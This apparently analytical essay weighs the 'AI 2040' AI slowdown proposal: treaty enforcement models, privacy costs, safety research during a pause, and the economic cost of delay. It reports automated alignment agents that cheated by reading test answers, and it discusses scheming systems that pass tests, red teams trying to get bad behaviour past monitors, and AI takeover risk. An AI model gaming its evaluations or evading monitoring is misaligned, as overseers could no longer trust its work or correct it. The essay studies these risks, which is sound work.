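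In the interview, Kokotajlo accepts that a country might get away with a breach. He imagines a new US president who favours AI, and American companies that have made real progress on alignment and have a plausible plan for building superintelligence. Other governments are worried, but not enough to wreck their own economies over it, so the United States goes ahead. He still thinks this would be much better than a race today, because the world would have spent several years studying the problem. He also reasons that if the risk looked too terrible, someone would be willing to act.

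That last point holds only if governments judge the risk correctly. A government might also fail to act because it hadn't decided in time, and its inaction then wouldn't be evidence that the project was safe.

To avoid that delay, Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a breach, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would cause an economic disaster. It would also conflict with Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen on keeping humans involved in military action.

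Kokotajlo calls Davidson's alternative, a hardware freeze, "very reasonable" and says he would be very happy with it, partly because a failure by governments to enforce the deal would then matter less.

### How long a response stays possible

A deal that both countries can enforce at first may become harder to enforce later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep adding chips. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more compute to close the same gap.

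Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts six months behind and cheats from the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It needs more than six months because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it starts cheating after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time.

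Each government then decides whether the deal is worth keeping. Gan gives each outcome a value:

- 3.2 for cheating without a timely response
- 2.5 for a pause that both countries respect
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other country advances.

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in the open race. With a probability *p* of being caught in time, cheating is worth

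1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*).

This equals 2.5, the value of respecting the pause, when *p* is about 32%. To make cheating unattractive, inspectors therefore need only about a one-in-three chance of catching a cheater in time.

As the time available shrinks, the two countries have to monitor more closely to keep that chance at 32%. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more than 1.5, the amount by which a respected pause beats an open race. In the baseline, the cost reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the time available falls to 6.9 months. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

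| Change to the baseline | Last month in which both countries would keep the deal |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Equal countries, with a 12-month lead needed to win | 12.4 |

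Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable by making it safer. Gan's simulation estimates that it would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk of catastrophe assumed for a respected pause raises the pause's value from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and lets each country spend more on monitoring. With cheaper monitoring, month 31.8 is only the point where the model stops applying, because a cheater who started later couldn't catch up before the pause was due to end.

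These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring without data, and assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm. The baseline also fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months if the leader cheats, although growing compute would help a cheating leader too. Even when the model supports a deal, an open race remains a possible outcome, because each country will race if it expects the other to.

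A 32% chance of detection deters a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. Catching nine cheaters in ten at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

*AI 2040* proposes holding AI at expert level for five years, more than three times as long as Gan's baseline of 19 months. But compute would grow much more slowly during the hold than Gan assumes, doubling about every 18 months (0.2 orders of magnitude a year). On a rough calculation that keeps Gan's other assumptions, this would stretch the baseline to between four and five years. *AI 2040* would also make the two countries more alike, since China would gain compute and everyone could read American research. Gan finds that a deal between equals can't start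 at the baseline cost unless a cheater needs a lead of at least 6.9 months to win.

The model also leaves out mutually assured compute destruction. If a caught cheater ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, Gan's formula would extend the baseline to about month 30. This assumes the other country would carry out the threat, which Davidson doubts.

Resuming the race may not be a believable threat either. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's example, the leader would at first rather wait than respond, because a race would be too dangerous. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the deal then lasts until month 10.4. When the risks are this high, destroying data centres has an advantage over racing because it slows both countries down.

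### Government access to private conversations

The inspections would also give governments access to much more than AI research. According to the critic, *AI 2040* would move nearly all AI use into data centres where governments could physically read the traffic. By the 2030s, people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan political campaigns, so a government that read their conversations could learn almost anything about them. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

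The plan does include zero data retention, meaning that a company keeps no record of what a customer asked. The critic lists the worldwide caps on computing power for each level of privacy:

| Data retention | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No zero-retention guarantee | 100 billion | 99.9% |

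The fully private tier would have about one chip for every 80,000 people, enough only for fairly weak AI. The middle tier would be much larger, with more than four times all the AI compute that existed at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. But the critic points out that the plan contains extensive measures to stop governments from leaving the deal and nothing comparable to make them respect zero retention, so they could keep the inspections and drop the privacy.

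Kokotajlo replied in the essay's comments that surveillance would be worse under every other plan except a shutdown, because under those plans fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. He accepted that the United States and China might switch to a more authoritarian version, but said the same could happen under the alternatives. He also offered two changes, saying that the plan would "still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of AI use under zero retention.

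Other commenters disagreed about how much would change. One noted that the US government can already, in theory, spy on conversations with AI systems that run on large companies' servers. Another replied that the government currently needs a good reason to demand a company's records, or has to lie about having one, while the plan would give it direct access to the hardware.

Governments could have direct access without their officials reading everything. In MIRI's design, computers in a sealed facility examine a random sample of records, and they could be limited to reporting whether a data centre had followed the rules. Governments would have to choose that design, though, and keep to it after signing the deal.

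The rules would mostly exempt home computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a covert project would need to use perhaps 5–10% of all the computers in the world, which no government could do secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan might limit sales or require chips to be redesigned so that they couldn't train AI.

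Losing open-weight models would affect more than the few people who run them at home. The critic argues that these models let medium-sized companies keep their data on their own servers, and let small providers compete by offering more privacy. Everyone else could switch to one if they came to distrust their government. The critic expects governments to ban such models even without a deal, but sees no reason to stop objecting.

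## The safety work that fills the slowdown

Inspections and deterrence can keep a slowdown going, but making AI systems safer depends on what people do with the time. One *AI 2040* author therefore argues that governments should aim for the most useful safety work, not just the longest delay. On this view, five years used well might reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than ten years used badly.

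### Effort and elapsed time

In the ten badly used years, AI development pauses at a low level of capability. Researchers get little help from AI systems, they study models unlike the later, dangerous ones, and developers keep using efficient designs even where safer ones exist. In the five well-used years, capable AI systems do much of the research, the systems under study resemble their successors, and developers can accept large losses in efficiency to use safer designs.

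Suppose today's safety researchers produce one unit of work a year. A ten-year halt gives them 10 units, and if half of that still applies to later systems, 5 are useful. In a five-year slowdown, AI might make the same researchers ten times as productive for the last three years. They would produce 32 units, and if 80% still applied, about 26 would be useful. But if the AI systems' contribution turned out to be worthless, the five years would yield only 4 useful units, fewer than the halt. (I.e. the ranking depends on an invented tenfold figure.)

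The same writer thinks solving alignment well enough might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed, in which case no politically realistic halt would be long enough without AI help. A slowdown could also leave the world worse off by using up political will and lead time while the stock of chips grows. The writer still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none.

### Paying the safety tax

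Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he doubts anyone can build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed, just as nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on safety. His main example is keeping AI reasoning in readable text, even though he supposes neuralese might be about five times as efficient.

In *AI 2040*, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. A fivefold compute penalty for readable reasoning would therefore put a developer about a year behind one that gave it up, counting compute alone. Few companies could accept that delay in a race, since Lifland and colleagues put the whole US lead over China at four to eight months. If every developer has to use readable reasoning, nobody falls behind by using it. In the late 2030s, when compute grows much more slowly, the same penalty would equal three and a half years of growth.

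Other safety taxes mostly take time. Companies train models on large collections of coding tasks, some of which can't be solved as intended, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies look for such tasks and fix or remove them, but Kokotajlo says this isn't their highest priority while they are racing. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Together, these delays are one reason he thinks three months is far too short and that even a year probably is.

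### From monitoring to handover

The safety work in *AI 2040* starts with AI systems that nobody trusts. Several AI systems from different companies monitor every AI system as it works, while separate teams try to get bad behaviour past the monitors and developers fix the weaknesses those teams find. People can start to rely on the monitoring once the teams have tried hard to get past it and failed. Kokotajlo thinks this is achievable for work at human level, because a human expert can still say what the correct behaviour would have been. The tests give confidence only about the kinds of failure that someone thought to include.

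He expects the monitoring to reveal that the systems are misaligned in fairly ordinary ways, such as being dishonest some of the time because of their training. Researchers can then change the training and see how the behaviour changes. They can also improve interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and redesign models to rely more on readable reasoning. The goal of this stage is an expert-level system with a very strong aversion to lying.

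Before putting such systems to work in large numbers, people would want good behaviour in tests, no sign of secret plans inside the model, and an explanation of how training produced both. Kokotajlo imagines textbooks that show when a model learns the concept of honesty and when it begins to act on it. He is optimistic that a couple of years and a huge investment could achieve this. That still wouldn't prove that the system would stay honest in untested situations or build honest successors.

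As Kokotajlo understands their view, MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail at this stage because people would approve systems that only seemed aligned. All the later work depends on getting this stage right.

If people succeed in making expert-level AI systems honest, they can put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. These systems would look for designs that people can understand from the ground up, or for mathematical proofs that a system will behave as intended. The resulting AI might no longer be purely a neural network. Computers can check a proof line by line, but people would still have to judge whether its definition of honesty was right. Kokotajlo accepts that there may be no robust solution.

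The last step is to hand the research over to AI. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt describes a full handover, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage other dangers and make the strategic decisions. People would still make the long-term choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth, and some human institution could still correct the systems.

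Greenblatt thinks people would first need evidence that the systems are not scheming (pretending to be aligned while working towards their own goals). They would also need evidence that the systems do good work on confusing, open-ended problems where nobody can check the answer, with judgement about as good as that of the best human experts, and that both conditions would hold through the equivalent of decades of work. He admits that nobody knows what level is sufficient.

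He would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are harder to align and oversee. He worries that companies will instead keep raising capabilities and put off the handover because it sounds frightening. Control might then pass to AI systems anyway, without anyone deciding it should, as people become too slow to follow events.

### Twenty-five years of thought in three months

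Kokotajlo's billion AI researchers would think 100 times as fast as people. If they could work at full speed throughout, each would do 25 years' worth of thinking in three months and 300 years' worth in three years.

Some work won't speed up, though. If a share *h* of the work still runs at human speed and the rest runs 100 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/100).

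| Share of work at human speed | Overall speed-up | Progress in three months | Progress in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 years | 300 years |
| 1% | 50 | 13 years | 151 years |
| 10% | 9 | 2.3 years | 28 years |
| 33% | 3 | 9 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 2 | 6 months | 6 years |

Fast thinking doesn't shorten experiments. If each experiment needs a four-week training run and builds on the last, researchers can complete three in three months and 39 in three years, however quickly they think between runs. Running many experiments at once helps only when none depends on another's results.

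A shortage of chips has a similar effect. By Cotra's square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in research labour with the same compute gives ten times the progress, or 2.5 years of progress in three months and 30 years in three years. The rule may be too pessimistic for safety research, because Greenblatt expects it to depend more on thinking and less on compute than capability research does.

Human review could be a much tighter limit. A billion AI researchers working at 100 times human speed for three years would do 300 billion researcher-years of work. If each researcher-year produced one paper, and 10,000 people each checked a paper a week, they would check about 1.5 million papers in three years, or one in every 200,000. They could have AI systems summarise the rest and check each other's results, but that would again mean relying on AI judgement. The 300 years of research would therefore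 be useful mainly to people who already trust the systems, because people who need to check the research themselves could use very little of it.

Greenblatt sees little benefit in building smarter AI just to speed up safety work before a handover. If people need several months to understand and verify the results, it hardly matters whether the AI works 20 times or 500 times as fast as they do.

### When there are only months

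Greenblatt and Larsen describe the alignment roadmap, *AI 2040*'s supplement on alignment research, as a very rough draft. According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap assumes that the careful company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company prepares until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive. It then gets as much safety work as it can from its AI systems while treating them as possible schemers. It pauses once the systems are capable enough that they could take over safety research if they were also aligned. Larsen estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI would by then be speeding up AI research by a factor of 5 to 100.

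The company uses most of its lead on this pause and then hands over to the AI systems, keeping some of the lead so they have time to do the job properly. Greenblatt guesses that after a good handover, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. But a good handover is what a company in a hurry would find hardest to achieve.

Greenblatt estimates that AI would make safety research about three times as fast, on average, over the period in which it speeds up AI research labour by between 3 and 15 times. One version of the estimate raises the labour speed-up to the power of 0.6, which gives 1.9 at the start of the period and 5.1 at the end. He expects safety research to gain less because it is harder to check. At three times the speed, the two to nine months in his Plan C would allow as much safety research as 6 to 27 months without AI. The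 one to three years in his Plan B would be equivalent to three to nine years, and a ten-year slowdown to thirty.

With so little time, the company has to give up on proofs and new designs and rely on three kinds of test. It tests whether its monitoring would stop a misaligned system, experiments on models it has deliberately made misaligned, and checks how its real systems behave on tasks like those they would do after the handover. It then keeps improving the systems until they do well on these tests, while trying not to teach them merely to pass. The company might have to do this with systems that reason in neuralese, because avoiding neuralese wouldn't be feasible. Greenblatt and Larsen think that even if a company followed the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI would arguably be the most likely outcome.

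They advise a company that catches a system scheming to tell the public, keep records that sceptical outsiders could verify, reconsider how it uses the system, and use the evidence to press for an international slowdown. But they think governments might not act, and that the company might then have to keep using systems it suspected of scheming. Training the system not to repeat the behaviour might only make the scheming harder to catch. A ten-year slowdown would give the company time to scrap the system and start again.

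Some safety options take years regardless of what the company does. One is emulating human brains on computers, which might be possible within three to five years of having fairly powerful AI, given enormous funding and a lot of AI labour. Emulated people could then oversee AI systems at close to the systems' own speed. The hold in *AI 2040* might be long enough for this, but Greenblatt and Larsen think a company with only months would have almost no chance of achieving it. In Greenblatt's Plan D, where the company's leaders make little effort, the safety team couldn't even choose when to pause.

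### Can people trust safety research done by AI?

AI systems can already do some alignment research well. In the experiment that IFP cites, Claude models and two human researchers worked on a small version of the problem of how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model acted as the teacher of a stronger one. The Claude models closed 97% of the gap between the teacher's ability and the student's full ability, while the human researchers closed 23%.

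The two people tried four of the most promising known methods. Nine copies of Claude then worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. Each agent had a vague starting direction, a workspace and access to a shared forum, and otherwise worked alone. The agents worked many more hours than the people did, but being able to add hours at $22 each is the sort of advantage that supporters of *AI 2040* are counting on.

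Some of the agents cheated, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. Another ran code against the tests and read off the answers. Anthropic was able to catch both because the task had a score and people could see how the agents had obtained it. The gains also vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

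A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), followed in August. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce known faults in a model, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents raised scores on several public safety benchmarks while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

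The study shows that a developer can use agents to make steady progress on faults it knows how to measure. It doesn't show that the agents have better ideas than people, because the people had only one attempt each, whereas the agents could keep improving their methods against a benchmark. The researchers deliberately avoided harder problems, such as finding information that a model has learned but doesn't reveal. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging" in general.

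A handover depends on the kind of work these experiments left out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system was safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research was trying to deceive anyone. Most results in alignment research leave some uncertainty, and the errors are related because studies share methods and assumptions. AIs that are copies of one model also share its training and blind spots.

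Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and would all miss the danger if it were, the chance is at least 5%. A million more studies based on that assumption wouldn't reduce it. More evidence can also make the shared assumption harder to find. Using models from several companies, as the monitoring in *AI 2040* does, should help somewhat, though those companies train their models on much of the same text.

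Greenblatt and Larsen suggest testing AI systems on hard problems where people already know the answer and the AI doesn't. A system could try to rediscover unpublished work by safety researchers, or use only information from 2005 to propose a strategy for AI that people can judge with hindsight. It could also design a rocket without testing any part of it, and people would then build the rocket to see whether it flew. They hope that a system that reasons well about hard-to-check problems in physics will also do so in safety research.

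These tests seem to be the most promising answer to the trust problem, but they assume that the system is trying its best. A scheming system could do well on the rocket test and then do subtly bad work on alignment, so Greenblatt thinks avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty and treats it separately from the tests.

Adding more agents might also create new problems. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. The plan in *AI 2040* would rely on far larger teams than anyone has assembled.

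### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Even reliable research on today's systems may not apply to later ones. Anthropic's student-and-teacher result, for example, came from a student with about 4 billion weights and a teacher with about half a billion, both far smaller than frontier models.

Studying scheming requires a similar extrapolation. Researchers can train a model to behave as they imagine a schemer would, but a real schemer may behave quite differently. They would learn more from a model that began scheming on its own, if they could catch one. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that such natural cases account for half the value of this kind of research, and models trained to imitate schemers for a sixth. He attributes the remaining third to models that resemble schemers in some abstract way, such as a model that expresses conservative opinions only to users it believes are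 conservative.

Holding AI at expert level for years would reduce this problem, since researchers could study the same kind of system that would later take over the research. A pause at today's level wouldn't allow that. But even during such a hold, experiments on expert-level systems couldn't fully show how superintelligence would behave. To address this, Kokotajlo proposes a chain of trust, in which each generation has the time and resources to make sure that the next is at least as well aligned.

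If each link in such a chain independently had a 95% chance of holding, a chain of ten links would have a 60% chance. At 99% per link, it would have a 90% chance. Greenblatt hopes that the links would get stronger, because a sufficiently aligned and wise system would work on making its successors more aligned and wiser than itself. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible but says the starting point might be very hard to reach. A chain that begins with a slightly dishonest system could get worse with every generation.

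### Institutions, security and public understanding

Governments would also have to prepare for the handover, and much of that work is limited by how fast people work. Kokotajlo points out that people would still think at human speed even if AI systems thought 100 times faster. A five-year hold might give AI systems centuries' worth of thinking time for research, but it would include only one or two US presidential elections.

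The regulators who approve each step would need good judgement and protection from the companies they regulate. Larsen's list of problems he would like others to take up includes designing such a regulator and making government work better in general. He says US domestic governance is one of the parts of *AI 2040* that its writers are especially unsure about. He expects governments to face economic pressure from industry worth tens of trillions of dollars.

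Security would need to improve throughout the slowdown. The first priority in the alignment roadmap is to protect model weights from theft. Developers would also have to stop outsiders from tampering with a model's training, because a hidden loyalty could affect every later generation after a handover. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics would protect people if an AI system escaped control anyway. A company with only months would mostly have to neglect these defences.

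Kokotajlo also wants the public to have honest AI advisers that forecast well, so that voters can see through propaganda and notice if they are losing power. He wants the United States and China to agree not to train AI systems to be extremely persuasive. In the scenario, inventors produce reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to take lie-detector tests. Kokotajlo admits this could have gone badly, with powerful people using the detectors to purge potential whistleblowers while never being tested themselves.

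## What delay costs

A slowdown would give safety researchers more time, but it would also delay any benefits of better AI. In the meantime, some people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. The economy might grow more slowly, AI companies and their investors would lose profits, and the world would stay exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

### Lives lost by waiting

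The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. If better AI would eventually prevent a share *s* of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.75% × *s* of the population. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would, on average, save as many lives as it loses if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.75 × *s* percentage points.

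| Share of deaths that better AI would prevent | Cut in extinction risk needed for a one-year delay | For a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 points | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 0.37 points | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 0.075 points | 0.75 points |
| 1% | 0.0075 points | 0.075 points |

The ten-year column assumes that deaths stay at 62 million a year, although they will probably rise as populations age.

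How long new treatments take to spread has little effect on the total loss from a delay. If they took 15 years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would push back every stage by a year, and the total loss would still be the number of deaths that AI could eventually prevent each year.

A slowdown may delay medicine much less than it delays superintelligence, and the delay to medicine matters more. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the path in *AI 2040* could bring cures for cancer by 2035, five years before superintelligence. If a race would have produced equally good medicine in 2032 and the slowdown produced it in 2036, the relevant delay would be four years and the break-even cut would be 3 points times *s*. A thirty-year halt would need a cut of 22 points times *s*, but *s* should then exclude deaths that ordinary research, existing models and permitted narrow AI could prevent during the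 halt.

### Years of life and future people

Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the break-even, because most people who die are old. Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If preventing a death gave someone ten more years, the break-even would fall to a quarter of its value. If AI ended ageing, the break-even would return to 0.75 points, because a person who died during the delay would lose as many future years as a person killed by AI.

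Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, so someone who cares about them will accept a longer delay for the same reduction in extinction risk.

| What counts | Cut in extinction risk needed for a one-year delay, if *s* is 100% |
|---|---|
| Lives of people alive today | 0.75 points |
| Their years of life, if a prevented death adds ten years | 0.19 points |
| Their years of life, if AI ends ageing | 0.75 points |
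| Lives, if future people together count nine times as much as everyone alive | 0.075 points |

Bostrom made an extreme version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Delaying technology means losing an enormous number of potential future lives, but far fewer than would be lost to extinction. If humanity could have a billion good years ahead, a year's delay loses a billionth of them, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people who already exist and reaches a very different conclusion.

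### Bostrom's models of optimal timing

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model offers a choice between launching it now and never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

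(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or *x* below about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on how much people value years in the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 as about 33, so the limit falls to 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72%. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33% even without discounting.

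A slowdown is a choice about when to launch, so Bostrom's timing models are more relevant. In these models, safety work gradually reduces the risk while people keep dying. The best delay is usually under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow progress also favours one because waiting achieves little.

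Without discounting, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it would cut the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch now would go well. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, another year is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about 2 percentage points (2.5% × 80%).

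But only about 0.75% of people die each year, because most are young enough that their risk of dying is low. Bostrom's assumption exaggerates deaths in the early years of a delay by a factor of more than three. With the actual rate, a cut of 0.6 points would be enough. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a fifth of what remains each year. On a rough calculation, Bostrom's death rate implies waiting about three years and launching at 10% risk, while the actual rate implies waiting more than eight years and launching at 3%. The longer wait is much closer to the timetable in *AI 2040*.

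Other changes to the model can make the best launch date earlier or later. If people value each extra year of life less than the one before, they should wait longer. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a government that gave priority to the worst-off would launch sooner. Discounting usually favours waiting because it reduces the value of living for centuries, but it can favour an earlier launch if life after superintelligence would be much better.

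Bostrom also lets safety progress vary over time. He assumes that once researchers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, they make very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Progress then slows for several years and finally almost stops. The best plan in many of his scenarios, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that system quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

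This supports putting the slowdown near the point when AI can automate AI research, but not necessarily making it last a decade. The length of his pauses follows largely from the assumption that safety progress comes early. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop and start again several times, which would spread that progress over more years.

Bostrom assumes in most versions that people get none of the medical benefits until launch, whereas *AI 2040* would have expert-level systems working on medicine throughout the hold. In one example, though, he supposes people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then involve about as many deaths as 9.5 years at today's rates (5 years at the full rate and 45 at a tenth of it). If AI largely stopped ageing during the slowdown, people alive today could therefore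 accept a much longer wait for the other benefits.

In another version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is. Its risk of causing a catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a risk of 30% fails the test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and to keep working after failures. But such tests would rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and Bostrom doesn't include a dangerous system that deliberately passes them.

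### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. His model assumes a constant chance of extinction in each year that AI is used, and a planner decides how many years to use it before stopping for good.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI then brings them a permanent gain worth 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so they should continue. But as they get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

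If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefits of extra income fade faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), they reach it after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. So the answer depends mostly on how much people who are already rich would gain from becoming richer. As Bostrom notes, the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality, because people are then accepting a risk of death in exchange for longer lives.

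Jones's basic model leaves out safety research, so it can show when to stop using a dangerous AI but not whether a slowdown would make the AI safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give a reason for speed that applies even to people who care only about survival. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they assume that some stages of technology are dangerous for as long as the world stays in them, and that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. If a dangerous stage carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the total risk is 26% over 30 years and 14% over 15.

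The argument is weaker if speed itself is the danger, as in an intelligence explosion too fast for people to follow. Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise that acceleration can raise the total risk if it adds enough danger directly or if governments respond badly enough. Their model still gives a good reason to keep developing other technologies, such as vaccines, while slowing frontier AI.

### How much growth a slowdown would give up

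The slowdown in *AI 2040* would still bring the fastest economic boom in history. 80,000 Hours reports that the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, before the world's governments limit growth to about one doubling a year because they fear rapid growth will be destabilising. They enforce the limit with tradable quotas on compute and robots.

Kokotajlo attributes this growth to an expanding workforce of AI systems and robots. An AI system as good as the best human experts can do desk jobs, and robots can later do physical ones. The human population grows slowly, but factories might double the number of chips and robots once or twice a year. Output grows at about the same rate as this artificial workforce once it is larger than the human one.

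The size of the boom comes from the scenario's own economic model. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output in the model grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. This result depends on robots being able to do nearly all physical work, and on factories being able to keep doubling production without running short of other inputs.

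Economists mostly expect much less. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding, but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because the economy responds with long lags. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed experts on US growth, both in general and if AI progressed rapidly. Wachter and Wachter estimate long-term growth with wide uncertainty.

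Models that assume more automation give higher figures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic, describes modest, substantial and extreme changes by 2030. Moll and Imas note that growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations of the world economy that include obstacles such as cautious investors and the difficulty of moving workers to new jobs. The table shows the effect of each growth rate if it lasted ten years, though most of these researchers don't predict that it would.

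| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, general forecast | 2.5% | 1.3 times |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, rapid AI progress | about 4% | 1.5 times |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 1.5–1.6 times |
| Wachter and Wachter | about 7% | 2 times |
| Epoch AI, with 40% of tasks automated | 12% | 3.1 times |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 10% or more | at least 2.6 times |
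| AI Futures Project, during the slowdown | about 70% on average | 200 times |

A full stop would give up more than controlled growth would, but forecasts differ on how much more. RAND estimates that an economy in which autonomous AI can completely replace people would grow an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one in which AI only assists them. If the economy with assistive AI grew 2% a year, it would be about 30% smaller than the autonomous one after ten years. RAND treats the 3.8-point estimate as an upper bound because it assumes that advanced AI is safe and works as intended.

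By the AI Futures Project's figures, a country that grew at 3% a year under a full stop would end the decade richer than today but more than 99% poorer than it would have been under *AI 2040*. If the project's growth forecast is right, governments would find it hard to keep giving up that much income.

The cost of *AI 2040* itself is much harder to see in these numbers, because a race would also have to produce superintelligence that people survive. If it did, the economy might more than double each year. But by Jones's reasoning, people who are already dozens of times richer would gain little from that extra speed compared with what they would lose by dying.

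### Investors and companies

Investors have more reason to object than these totals suggest, because they usually discount future income heavily. If shareholders discount the profits they expect from advanced AI at 10% a year, a one-year delay reduces the present value of those profits by 9%, and a ten-year delay by 61%. At the 3% rate Bostrom uses, a ten-year delay would reduce it by only 26%.

Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. The proposal in *AI 2040* would also reduce the leading companies' share of that value, because dozens of competitors would sell similar models and AI would become a commodity. On the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Larsen and Dean discuss why AI stocks might do worse than a broad index.

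Much of this loss would be a transfer rather than a loss to society. If competition cuts a company's profits by $10 billion and its customers pay $10 billion less, the world is no poorer. Adding shareholders' losses to lost growth would also count some of the same money twice.

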